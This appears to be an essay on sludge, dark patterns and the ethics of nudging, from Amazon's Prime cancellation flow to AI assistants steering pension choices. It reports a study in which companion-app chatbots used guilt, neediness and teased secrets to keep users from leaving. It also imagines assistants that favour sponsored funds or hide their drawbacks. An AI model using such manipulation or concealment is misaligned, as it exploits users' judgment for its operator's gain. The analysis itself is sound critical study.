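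To cancel Amazon Prime, a member had to go through a process the company named Iliad, after Homer's epic. She opened the Prime page, chose to manage and then to end her membership, and clicked "Continue to Cancel" on two successive pages that also offered reminders, discounts and a button to stay. The last page had five buttons, and only the bottom one ended the membership immediately. Cancelling took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone, while joining took one or two, according to Quartz.

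Vice reports that internal documents obtained by the news site Insider showed cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. The figure compares two periods, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

Amazon settled in September 2025, as the trial was beginning, so the trial never determined whether the cancellation process was illegal. The FTC announced a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43, slightly less than three months of membership at the price in the complaint. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they had used to join. The company maintained that it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). Amazon sent automatic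 refunds in November and December 2025 and expected to pay later claims in late 2026, according to California Insider's *Amazon Customers Still Eligible for FTC Settlement Payments*.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A chatbot can ask a customer to stay, whereas a website can only add more pages before she can leave. Companion apps offer conversation with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people talk. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

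The researchers held 200 short conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the last message was a goodbye from a prepared list. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the character by going. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none.

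De Freitas and colleagues see this as evidence that the companies' aims shape how the apps behave. That is plausible, but a single exception is weak evidence. Some of the apps also let users create characters, and a character's clinginess may have come from its creator or from the fiction that models learn from. The replies would have the same effect on the user whatever their source.

To measure that effect, the researchers ran a randomised experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, but people could carry on for up to ten more minutes.

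| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Plea not to leave because it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
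| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one. The hint worked best, by making people curious. None of the replies worked by making people expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to restrain them.

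The experiment measured a brief delay among people who had no history with the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same character for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleas. An extra 82 seconds every day would add up to more than eight hours a year, but hinting at a secret would presumably stop working once a few secrets had disappointed the user. In a further experiment, the manipulative replies made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive, so a company would be most tempted to keep the replies that appeal to curiosity.

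These replies are clearly dark patterns. They are also sludge if social awkwardness counts as friction. It probably should, since research on administrative burden already includes embarrassment and stigma among the burdens people face.

### How a sludge audit works

The government of New South Wales, in Australia, developed the method for auditing sludge that many other governments now follow. The OECD's *Spotting the sludge* explains that auditors list every action a person takes, from finding the service to getting a result, then estimate how long each action takes and score its difficulty. They also note where people might feel embarrassed, anxious or excluded, and whether some groups have to take a longer route.

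Two further measurements make an audit more revealing. One is the number of people who give up at each step. Small losses add up, because the share who finish is the product of the shares who complete each step:

share who finish = share completing step 1 × share completing step 2 × … × share completing the last step

If 95% of people complete each of six steps, only 74% reach the end. IFA Magazine's *Five ways to conduct a good sludge audit* recommends that financial firms compare cancelling a service with signing up for it. Six clicks may be reasonable for a complicated task, but they are hard to defend if the same company can sign people up in one or two.

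Auditors can also put a monetary value on the time, but the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Sunstein, for example, estimates the time saved by an American programme that gives enrolled air travellers a faster security line. He assumes that five million members use it four times a year and save 20 minutes each time, and he calculates a total of roughly 400 million hours, worth at least $1 billion. But saving 20 minutes on each of 20 million trips adds up to 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, which is worth $180 million at his rate of $27 an hour.

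Alex Galassi of the New South Wales Behavioural Insights Unit said in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation* that the state had completed more than 110 audits by 2025. One audit led the state's heritage agency to automate a manual task, which cut 41 hours from the time it took to process councils' requests for advice. An employee of the same agency tried to nominate a site for the heritage register and found the process almost impossible to navigate, even with her inside knowledge. Galassi also reported that agencies sometimes make forms difficult in order to keep out ineligible applicants, which makes the forms harder for everyone and doesn't necessarily keep those applicants out.

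The heritage agency wanted to find its sludge, but a company that profits from sludge might use the same audit to learn which obstacles work best. Sunstein accepts that some firms will learn that sludge is in their interest, and thinks regulation will often be the right response. Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, proposes audits as a tool for regulating deceptive design online.

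### Auditing an assistant

Suppose a shop replaces its refund desk with a support bot. An employee who stalls a customer costs the shop wages, but a bot can ask for the order number again, offer a voucher and promise a reply in three days at almost no cost. The shop may not intend the delay, since a bot with no power to issue refunds can only keep talking or pass the customer on. An auditor could send the bot a few hundred valid refund requests, record how many steps and minutes each one takes, and count how many end in payment. She could then compare the refund times with how long the same bot takes to complete a sale.

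Settings need the same scrutiny. Ruth may not want her assistant to use her past conversations when it decides which pension funds or advertisements to show her. The illustrative audit below uses invented numbers and tracks 1,000 users who set out to switch off personalised recommendations.

| Step | Time | Users still going afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open the settings menu | 10 seconds | 960 |
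| Find the switch, under "Data and history" | 45 seconds | 720 |
| Turn it off | 5 seconds | 710 |
| Read a warning that answers will be less useful, and confirm | 15 seconds | 600 |
| Open another page and delete saved memories | 60 seconds | 450 |

Switching off takes users five steps and 135 seconds, and fewer than half finish. If switching on took one tap and three seconds on a welcome screen, switching off would take 45 times as long.

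The biggest loss, 240 people, comes from hiding the switch under an unhelpful name, which benefits no user. The company could fix this by letting people turn off personalisation by asking in the chat. The loss of 110 people at the warning is harder to judge. If the warning is true, some of them have learned something and changed their minds, which is the purpose of a good warning. The company could test this by showing the warning to a random half of users and asking everyone a week later whether they had the setting they wanted. Deleting memories can't be undone, so a separate confirmation is reasonable, but sending people to another page to find it is not.

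The auditor should also check that the switch works. If Ruth turns it off and the assistant keeps choosing funds based on her history, the company has deceived her, and reducing the number of clicks needed to turn it off won't fix that.

### Assistants that remove sludge, and friction worth keeping

Assistants can also help people get through other organisations' sludge. They can explain which benefits people may qualify for, fill in the forms and spare them awkward conversations with officials, which would reduce all three of the costs that Herd and Moynihan describe. *Vulnerability to and acceptability of different types of sludge* (2025), a survey of 1,591 people in Ireland, found that jargon-filled documents and hard-to-navigate websites were among the obstacles to which people felt most vulnerable. Language models are well suited to helping with both.

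A long cancellation process wouldn't bore an agent, but the agent might still choose the wrong option. Agents in the grocery experiments usually kept whatever product the page had preselected, so a page that preselected "pause" instead of "cancel" might catch some of them, although a clear instruction to cancel should help. An assistant also may not remove every company's sludge equally, which could be tested by asking it to cancel the user's subscription to the assistant itself.

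Making forms easier also has drawbacks. An assistant that fills in a person's benefits claim needs to know her income and perhaps her health, and she may be held responsible for its mistakes. Some of the friction it removes will also have had a purpose. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein lists several defences of friction, including that it protects privacy and directs benefits to those who need them most, but he concludes that most are "far more attractive in principle than in practice".

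Friction is most justified when a decision is hard to reverse. Before Ruth's AI agent moves her pension to a new fund, it could show her the fund and its yearly charge and wait for her approval. That would take her a minute, and she may keep the fund for thirty years. Asking for the same approval before every grocery order would be sludge, because she can correct a wrong choice of pasta the following week.

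## When steering someone's choice is legitimate

Steering is legitimate when the people it affects have no good complaint about anyone's right to steer them. Suppose Ruth's agent chooses the new fund, shows it to her with its charge, and waits for her approval. She can refuse, but she might still object if she learned that the agent's maker earned a commission on that fund. Even if the influence is small, easy to resist and good for her, she can ask what right anyone had to exert it.

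Government nudge units have faced such complaints since they began. The standard defence combines four premises:

- Some choice architecture is unavoidable, because options have to appear in some order and something has to happen to people who do nothing.
- Every option stays open.
- The nudge steers people towards what they themselves would judge better.
- Whoever does the steering answers to the public.

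Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging mainly on the grounds that some influence on choices is unavoidable, that people can still choose otherwise, and that nudges should make people better off by their own judgment. In *Nudge*, they also ask governments to use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. Later philosophers have put much more emphasis on public control.

No single premise is enough to make steering legitimate. A pension scheme needs a default fund, but that doesn't settle which fund it should be. The freedom to leave a bad default is of little use to someone who never looks at it, and even a good default may be objectionable if nobody can challenge the people who set it.

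### Someone has to pick the default

Thaler and Sunstein argue that since the order of food in a cafeteria will influence pupils anyway, the director might as well choose an order that is good for them. The philosophers Hausman and Welch answered this argument in a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They accept that framing, inertia and short-sightedness often shape people's choices whether or not anyone nudges them, but argue that a deliberate arrangement, unlike an accidental one, "imposes the will of one agent on another". For example, a saver who lazily picks the first fund on an alphabetical list makes the choice herself, but if the pension company put that fund first because it expected her to be lazy, the company made part of the choice.

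Once the director knows the order matters, leaving it alone is deliberate too, as defenders can point out, but she could also shuffle the dishes every day. Hausman and Welch do not object to nudges that counteract people's weaknesses without pushing them towards one option, such as cooling-off periods and rules that make people choose actively. They also accept that shaping a choice is permissible when nobody can avoid shaping it.

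Many nudges are avoidable, though. A pension scheme must do something with the contributions of people who pick no fund, but a government doesn't have to send reminders or put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Unavoidability therefore justifies having some default or order of options, but it does little to justify any particular one.

### Freedom to refuse and control over one's judgment

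Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, which depends on the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which they define as a person's control over their evaluations and deliberation. An employer that offers a voluntary pension plan gives its staff a new option. If it also designs the plan around their known weaknesses, it pushes them towards one choice, and what they choose partly reflects the employer's tactics.

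Hausman and Welch suggest that such influence can threaten liberty more than open compulsion. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has decided to wear it, whereas someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message on television has not decided to in the same sense.

One way to detect this loss of control is to see how people react when they learn what influenced them. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) describes buyers who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, the buyers usually try to be more consistent, which suggests that they had acted on something they don't regard as a good reason. Ruth might react similarly if she learned that she had picked a fund because it came first.

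In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies that information, warnings and reminders leave people better able to choose their own way. This is convincing for calorie labels but less so for defaults, which work largely because people do nothing. Hausman and Welch themselves offer a better defense of defaults. If similar weaknesses would have affected a choice anyway, deliberately shaping it arguably makes it no less the person's own.

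Their remaining objection is about respect. They think a government should be reluctant to influence its citizens by anything except rational persuasion. This standard is demanding because, as they acknowledge, persuasion also works through a pleasant smile or an air of authority. It also seems too strict for an employer that enrols people in a pension plan they have been meaning to join for years.

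Bovens's distinctions are more useful here. He is less worried when a nudge helps people overcome ignorance, inertia, weak will or queasiness, as when someone is willing to donate her organs but hates thinking about it. He is more worried when the nudge serves society at the person's expense, or when she believes, perhaps rightly, that what suits most people doesn't suit her.

### Two accounts of manipulation

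Hausman and Welch suggest that manipulating someone means bypassing their reason. On this view, giving people facts and valid arguments is acceptable, but exploiting their inattention or fear of losses is suspect.

On another account, manipulation is hidden influence. Bovens imagines a government that inserts pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice. Even if the government announced the policy, viewers couldn't tell when it was influencing them. A pupil in the cafeteria, by contrast, can see that the fruit comes first. Bovens therefore requires that a watchful person be able to recognise each use of a nudge and the intention behind it. He doesn't require a sign next to the fruit, partly because he expects nudges to work best "in the dark", a belief that later experiments have tested.

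Hansen and Jespersen (2013) sort nudges into four types, according to whether a nudge engages reflective thinking and whether people can see what it is doing. They conclude that nudging is not necessarily manipulation.

The two accounts lead to different judgments of some assistants. Suppose one assistant puts its maker's own fund first and adds, "We do this because many people pick the first option." It hides nothing, but it still exploits a weakness. A second assistant gives Ruth three true arguments for a fund and leaves out the exit fee. She can reason perfectly about everything she hears and still choose badly, because the assistant has hidden a fact she needed. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment behaved more like the second assistant, since they rarely lied but were selective with their warnings.

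Manipulation can be defined as deliberate influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's judgment or by hiding something they need to judge well. This definition includes some harmless acts, such as moving a bowl of nuts out of a dieter's sight, so manipulation needs a justification but is not always wrong.

### Whose judgment counts as the person's own

Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that they use this phrase in two senses.

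In one sense, a nudge makes people better off by their own judgment when they know they lack self-control and want help. Thaler tells a story about dinner guests like this, who were filling up on cashew nuts. He took the bowl to the kitchen, and they immediately thanked him. Sugden accepts that such people are better off by their own judgment, but he thinks these cases are much rarer than Thaler and Sunstein's argument requires.

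The other sense applies to Sugden's example of Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible, so he isn't acting against his better judgment. Anyone who claims that he wants a nudge has to work out what he would prefer if he had full information, perfect attention, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control.

Sugden doubts that people have such hidden preferences. The idea assumes a perfectly rational person inside each of us, whose wishes our ordinary psychology obstructs. If a cafeteria's display also affects people who make no errors, correcting for errors won't tell the cafeteria's director where to put the fruit. Sugden argues that in practice Thaler and Sunstein see that someone is obese and infer that he must have chosen badly, which is an expert's judgment rather than the eater's own.

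In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) replies that he and Thaler have always accepted a mild form of paternalism, and that the phrase "as judged by themselves" is meant to limit it. A satnav is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver picks the destination. Sunstein divides the cases into three groups.

Steering is easiest to justify when people already have a clear goal. Edna, an invented professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Other cases involve weak self-control, which Sunstein thinks is common. When he asked about 200 people online, 70% agreed that they had some problem with it. But people who admit to the problem may not want an employer or a government to deal with it.

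Mary's case is the hardest. She would be equally content with a cheap, basic health plan or an expensive, comprehensive one, and would judge herself better off with whichever was her default. Sunstein accepts that her judgment therefore can't be used to choose between them. He suggests working out directly which plan improves her welfare, or finding out what informed people pick when there is no default and they have to choose.

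This is a substantial concession, because Mary's judgment rules out plans she would dislike but someone else has to choose among the rest. Hausman, who had raised the autonomy objection with Welch, later challenged the same premise in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022). He argues that a person's corrected preferences can't be the standard for a nudge, because behavioural economics has found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. Satisfaction afterwards is also weak evidence, since a skilful salesman can leave his customers satisfied too.

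### How a good average can hide harm

Nudge units usually report how many people changed their behavior in the desired direction, but not whether those were the people who stood to benefit. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of sugary-drink customers to illustrate the problem. Inattentive customers drink too much because they ignore their health, while "health nuts" already drink the amount that is right for them. A warning label might have no effect on the inattentive customers and deter the health nuts from drinks they would have been right to enjoy.

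In Allcott and colleagues' model, a customer buys the drink if its true value to her, plus any misjudgment and the effect of the nudge, exceeds its price. In a simplified version with fixed prices and true values spread evenly around the price, the harm from misjudgments is proportional to their average square:

average harm ∝ (average misjudgment)² + variance of misjudgments

The misjudgment is squared because a larger one leads more people to buy by mistake and increases the loss from the worst purchases. Suppose half the customers are inattentive and overvalue a drink by 40p, and the other half value it correctly. A label then makes the second group undervalue it by 20p.

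| | Inattentive customers | Health nuts | Average misjudgment | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | +40p | 0p | +20p | 800 |
| After the label | +40p | −20p | +10p | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the label halves the average misjudgment, and sales fall as the government hoped. But harm rises by a quarter because the variance more than doubles.

To see whether this happens in practice, Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments. In one, people chose between hypothetical leases of a car that does 23 miles per gallon and one that does 30. In the other, they chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen. Labels reduced demand for the less efficient car and the sugary drinks. But they also increased the variance of misjudgments in both experiments, and the drink labels had the most effect on the people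 who needed them least.

The estimates suggest that, without a tax, the drink labels slightly increased the total benefit to society and the fuel labels slightly reduced it. With a tax at the ideal level, both kinds of label reduced the total benefit, because the tax had already corrected the average misjudgment. Graphic health warnings reduced demand more than enlarged nutrition labels did, but produced less benefit.

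The researchers don't expect their exact estimates to hold elsewhere, since the car choices were hypothetical and they needed strong assumptions to measure people's misjudgments about drinks. But regardless of those estimates, no one can conclude that a nudge made people better off by their own judgment without knowing who responded to it.

### Who controls the people who steer

Even if a nudge helps everyone, that doesn't explain why a particular person or institution should have the power to use it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls a power over someone's life "alien control" if that person can't control how others use it. Suppose a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, on condition that she returns it if he gives a day's notice. His partner restricts what he eats but does not have alien control over him, because he can end the arrangement.

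Some critics argue that citizens can't control nudges in this way because nudges are hard to see. Schmidt replies that a watchful citizen only has to be able to spot a nudge and find out its purpose with reasonable effort. Nudges often pass this test more easily than ordinary policies do. Few shoppers, for instance, could explain how European farm subsidies affect the price of their vegetables.

Control then comes from elections, courts, regulators and campaign groups that challenge what the government does. Most citizens can leave this to others most of the time. Schmidt compares them to a rider who lets her horse go where it likes but could pull on the reins at any moment.

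Voters exercise this control collectively, so a majority might elect a government that promises to nudge people, leaving individuals in the minority to live with nudges they never wanted. This is one reason Bovens thinks everyone should be able to detect nudges. An election also gives voters almost no say over the wording of a tax letter. Schmidt can answer that nobody votes on individual traffic rules either, but the strength of that answer depends on how well institutions check what governments do. He shows that democratic control of nudges is possible, but any particular unit may still escape it. BIT, for example, could work for private firms once it had left government.

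### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee examined these questions soon after BIT began, though its report, *Behaviour Change* (2011), was mainly about effectiveness. The committee found that nudges were less likely to work on their own, and that ministers' dislike of regulation had discouraged officials from considering it.

Witnesses to the committee raised two ethical concerns: how far a policy intrudes into people's lives and how covert it is. The two often conflict. A smoking ban is intrusive but obvious, while a rearranged cafeteria intrudes little but is easy to miss. Some witnesses argued that a policy needed "public permission". The committee disagreed, because the ban on smoking in public places had only modest support at first and became more popular later.

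It concluded that a policy's acceptability depends largely on whether it is proportionate. Judging this requires weighing the size of the problem and the evidence that the policy will work against intrusion, lost freedom and lack of transparency. Ministers should always be able to explain that evidence and why the policy is necessary.

In *Why the state should butt out of our personal lives*, Rob Lyons (2011), a columnist at the online magazine Spiked, complained that everyone was asking whether nudges worked and nobody was asking "what gives them the right?" This is partly fair, since the committee acknowledged that it had not explored the ethics in detail. Proportionality partly answers his question, because a government shouldn't interfere unless it can show a serious problem and a likely solution. But the smoking example is weaker support than it looks, because if a policy changes what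 people want, their later approval may be a product of the policy, like Mary's contentment with whichever health plan she was given.

The inquiry also led to some accountability. During a debate on the report, committee member May called government attempts to change behaviour "inherently controversial" (*Behaviour Change*, 2012). Two years later, the committee called the minister Oliver Letwin to explain how the government had evaluated its policies (UK Parliament, *Lords examine success of behaviour change policies*, 2014). He had to defend the programme in public, though the people it nudged gained no power to veto it.

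### Fear-based messages during Covid-19

The pandemic was a much harder test. On 22 March 2020, the day before the prime minister announced the UK's first lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists who advised the government, finished a paper on how to get people to keep their distance. They wrote that many people did not feel personally threatened enough. They suggested "hard-hitting emotional messaging" for the complacent, and said the messages should also tell people how to reduce the danger. In January 2021, the government ran advertisements showing hospital patients in oxygen masks, and asked viewers whether they could look the patients in the eyes and say they were helping by staying at home.

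In *A State of Fear* (2021), the journalist Laura Dodsworth accused the government of frightening people into obedience. Critics within the profession included Simon Ruda, a co-founder of BIT, who wrote in 2022 that the level of fear conveyed to the public had been the worst mistake of the pandemic response.

Defenders could answer that the virus was dangerous, so some fear was reasonable, and that people who ignored the rules endangered others. The SPI-B paper also proposed clearer information and appeals to people's duty to protect each other. Critics could quote the paper because the government later published it.

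The usual defence of nudges doesn't fit this case well. The messages supported legal restrictions, so the government had not left every option open. They were meant to protect other people as well as the viewer, so her own judgment of what is good for her matters less. Urgency counts in the government's favour, since Bovens thinks people have fewer qualms about a nudge when the problem is pressing.

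Whether the messages were manipulative depends on what they led people to believe. An accurate picture of intensive care can frighten viewers and still inform them. But if a message made a healthy twenty-year-old greatly overestimate her own risk so that she would protect her grandparents, it exploited her mistake when the real risk to them was reason enough. The advisers' recommendation to increase people's sense of personal threat was therefore riskier than their appeal to duty. Under the Lords' test, the size of the problem could justify strong measures, but the government also needed evidence that fear would work better than the alternatives and would not cause lasting harm.

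### Hypernudges

A government poster shows everyone the same thing. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for steering that is personalised and continually updated using large amounts of data. She describes three kinds of feedback: the system adjusts what a person sees in response to their behaviour, sends data about them to the operator, and uses patterns found across the whole population to adjust what each person sees.

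An assistant could do all this to Ruth. If she rejects a fund as too risky, it could emphasise the fund's long-term returns the next day. If savers of her age respond well to stories about early retirement, it could tell her one. An answer that is only tailored to her question isn't a full hypernudge, because the assistant doesn't learn from her response how to steer her or other users next time.

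Personalisation can make steering more legitimate, because a woman of 25 and a man of 64 shouldn't have the same pension default. Schmidt notes that some personalised nudges also let people choose how they are nudged, or whether they are nudged at all. But a nudge that is continually updated creates problems that a static one doesn't. A user can easily refuse one suggestion, but refusing becomes harder if the assistant uses every refusal to improve the next suggestion. The user's preferences may also move towards whatever the assistant promotes, so that their eventual approval is weak evidence that the steering was legitimate. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends testing AI systems for their potential to cause this "preference drift".

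### Three assistants for one pension

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant which of the twelve funds in her employer's scheme she should choose. One assistant favours funds with low fees, another favours a fund that pays the company behind the assistant, and a third favours the kind of fund she had last year in her previous job.

| Premise | Low fees | Fund that pays the company | Last year's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
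| Some choice architecture is unavoidable | Holds | Holds for having an order, but doesn't excuse the payment | Holds |
| Every option stays open | Holds if she can easily see the other funds | Holds formally, but means little if the assistant hides drawbacks | Holds if she can easily see the other funds |
| It steers her towards what she would judge better | Usually holds | Fails, except by luck | Holds if she really chose that fund and her needs are the same |
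| The steerer answers to the public | Mostly fails | Fails, and the company has a reason to serve the payer | Mostly fails, though Ruth could have direct control |

Favouring low fees is the easiest policy to defend, because few people would choose to pay more for the same investments. But the policy can still mislead some savers. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the provider with the lower management fee was the worse choice for small investments, because it charged more for each purchase. Ruth might also be willing to pay extra for a fund that avoids arms manufacturers. The assistant could compare total costs and ask her what else matters to her. It would then be steering her by her own judgment rather than by a general rule about savers.

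The assistant whose company takes payment would favour the same fund even if it suited Ruth badly, so her judgment plays no part in the recommendation. That is true even if, as the company could argue, the money keeps the assistant free to use and the fund happens to suit her. Having to put some fund first doesn't justify favouring this one, because the company could have ordered the funds by cost or at random. Ruth can still pick another fund, but if the assistant hides the drawbacks of the one it favours, she lacks the information to choose well. Hiding those drawbacks or the payment would also make the steering manipulative.

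To respect Ruth's preferences, the assistant should find out whether she actively chose last year's fund, and whether her reasons still apply, before repeating the choice. Schmidt gives websites that base defaults on past choices as an example of a company's nudge that can help people. But suppose Ruth had a low-risk fund last year only because her old employer had made it the default. The assistant would then be treating the employer's decision as her preference, and every further year in the fund would look like more evidence that she liked it. Even if she did choose the fund, she may have picked it when she was saving for a house and needed the money soon.

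Accountability changes most when a company does the steering instead of a government. Any assistant has to present its answer somehow, it can leave every fund available, and it may learn more about Ruth's goals than a government department could. But she can't vote out the company's managers, and no parliamentary committee routinely questions them about how the assistant ranks funds. As Schmidt points out, companies usually face more pressure from their shareholders than from the people they nudge. Accountability is weak even for the assistant that favours low fees, because its owner could change the ranking at any time without telling anyone.

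Ruth can stop using the assistant, and competition gives companies some reason to treat customers well. But she will leave over a biased recommendation only if she notices the bias, and most participants in the book experiment did not. An assistant could also give her direct control, for example by letting her set its ranking criteria and delete what it has stored about her. That would resemble the sweet cupboard arrangement, as long as the controls worked and the company couldn't quietly override them. Even with these controls, she might not have agreed to the steering.

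Shops steer customers too, as a company might point out, and the Lords committee noted that retailers don't tell customers why the sweets are where they are. But everyone in a shop sees the same shelves, and few customers take their layout as advice. The answer Ruth gets is private and may differ from everyone else's. She can see which fund came first, but not whether that was because of its cost, a payment or her own history, so even a watchful user couldn't apply Bovens's test. A government assistant that personalised its answers would have the same problem, even though voters could remove the government.

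Schmidt proposes regulating companies' nudges to bring them under democratic control. He argues that people who dislike being under someone else's power should want more public influence over choice architecture, because companies already nudge them without it. Regulating a company also interferes less with anyone's autonomy than nudging a person does. In evidence to the Lords, the philosopher Thomas Baldwin argued that liberal societies value individuals as rational agents, and that companies don't have the same claim to be left alone. The committee broadly agreed, and treated regulating companies as a more practical than ethical question. For AI assistants, the main practical difficulty is that regulators would have to examine many different private answers, whereas a critic of a tax reminder needs only a copy of the letter.

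## What transparency does and does not achieve

If Ruth can't see why her assistant put one fund first, the company could be made to tell her, but the ranking may still influence her. Researchers have tested disclosure on defaults and other nudges for more than ten years, and more recently on persuasive chatbots. In most of their experiments, people who knew about the influence still followed it to a considerable extent. This is reassuring for an employer with a sensible default pension, but it means disclosure may not protect a saver whose assistant earns a commission.

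### Five things a company could tell Ruth

Disclosure can cover quite different facts. The company behind Ruth's assistant could tell her:

- that steering occurs at all ("Our assistant sometimes promotes particular funds")
- that it is occurring now ("We have put this fund first")
- its purpose ("We would like more savers to choose this fund")
- its mechanism ("Many people pick the first option they see")
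- who benefits ("The provider pays us for each new customer")

A company could explain the psychology of list order in detail without mentioning the payment. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, argues that a disclosure meant to prevent manipulation must state at least that a nudge is present and what it aims to make people do. Some published experiments disclosed less than that. Ruth would also need to know who benefits, because a company that favours cheap funds and one that favours its sponsor could both truthfully tell her that they want her to choose a particular fund.

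### A general policy and a single answer

Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government has "type interference transparency" if it announces that it uses a certain kind of influence, and "token interference transparency" if people can recognise each particular use. The first is not enough on its own. If voters approved a programme of subliminal pictures of people eating carrots, they could not tell which pictures were being shown, and could only hope that nobody added advertisements for the governing party before the next election.

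Bovens expected explicit signs to weaken nudges, so he asked only that a watchful person be able to spot each one. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports that the House of Lords committee thought direct disclosure was ethically preferable but also accepted this weaker standard, partly because fuller openness might make the intervention less effective.

The gap between the two kinds of transparency is wider with an assistant. A line in the terms of service about "partner content" discloses the type of steering, but it doesn't help Ruth judge today's answer. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' physical signals, notes that a disclosure may reveal such a tactic without showing when or how it changed a particular reply. A "Sponsored" label on the fund the assistant praised is more specific, but it doesn't cover the caveats the assistant used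 to steer her away from the other funds.

Noticing an influence is different from being able to resist it, as De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. A saver who always compares total costs can resist the influence of a list's order without noticing it. People can also notice an influence and still follow it, and experiments can measure how often they do.

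### A default that people know about

Loewenstein and colleagues asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want when close to death and too ill to say. The form covered five treatments, including resuscitation, feeding tubes and ventilators. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received a form with answers that favoured prolonging life already ticked, while the other half received one with answers that favoured comfort already ticked.

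Some participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and others learned afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing pre-ticked.

| When participants learned about the default | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolong-life default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
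| After choosing, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults can work without deception. Their test was demanding because they also told participants that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody could take the pre-ticked answers as a recommendation. But their claim that policymakers could be transparent "with little diminution" in a nudge's impact is too optimistic. When people knew about the default in advance, the gap between the two default groups shrank by about two fifths, and it was no longer statistically significant for four of the five treatments considered individually.

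The defaults had no effect on a broader question about the overall goal of care, on which more than 75% of answers in every group favoured comfort. People with a firm view ignored the default whether or not they knew about it. The participants were highly educated and nobody's treatment depended on the form, so the researchers warn against concluding that nudges always work when disclosed.

### The evidence from 23 publications

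*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Nudges with a disclosure changed behaviour slightly more than the same nudges without one, by an average of g = 0.12 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.23), where g is d with a small correction for sample size. Disclosure did not clearly change how people felt about the nudge or its designer.

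The small advantage of disclosed nudges is probably not real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to −0.09 and −0.04, while a third raised it to 0.40, so even its direction depends on the correction used. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked equally well. Most of the advantage came from a miscellaneous category in which several disclosures included a request to help the researchers. For choices about health, the environment and charity, the average differences were between 0.01 and 0.05. The safer conclusion is that disclosure did not noticeably weaken the nudges in these experiments.

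Those experiments cover a narrow range. Defaults account for 88% of the effects, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The two field studies concerned food, and their average difference was 0.02. There is very little evidence about disclosing nudges that rely on the order of a list or the wording of a description, which are the kinds an assistant would use most.

Michaelsen reviewed much of the same research and found a more basic problem: many participants didn't take in the disclosure. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. Others noticed the nudge without being told. In one experiment, 71% of students spotted the default on their own. If the "transparent" and "covert" groups know roughly the same amount, they will behave alike. These studies therefore show much more about the effect of publishing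 a disclosure than about the effect of people understanding it.

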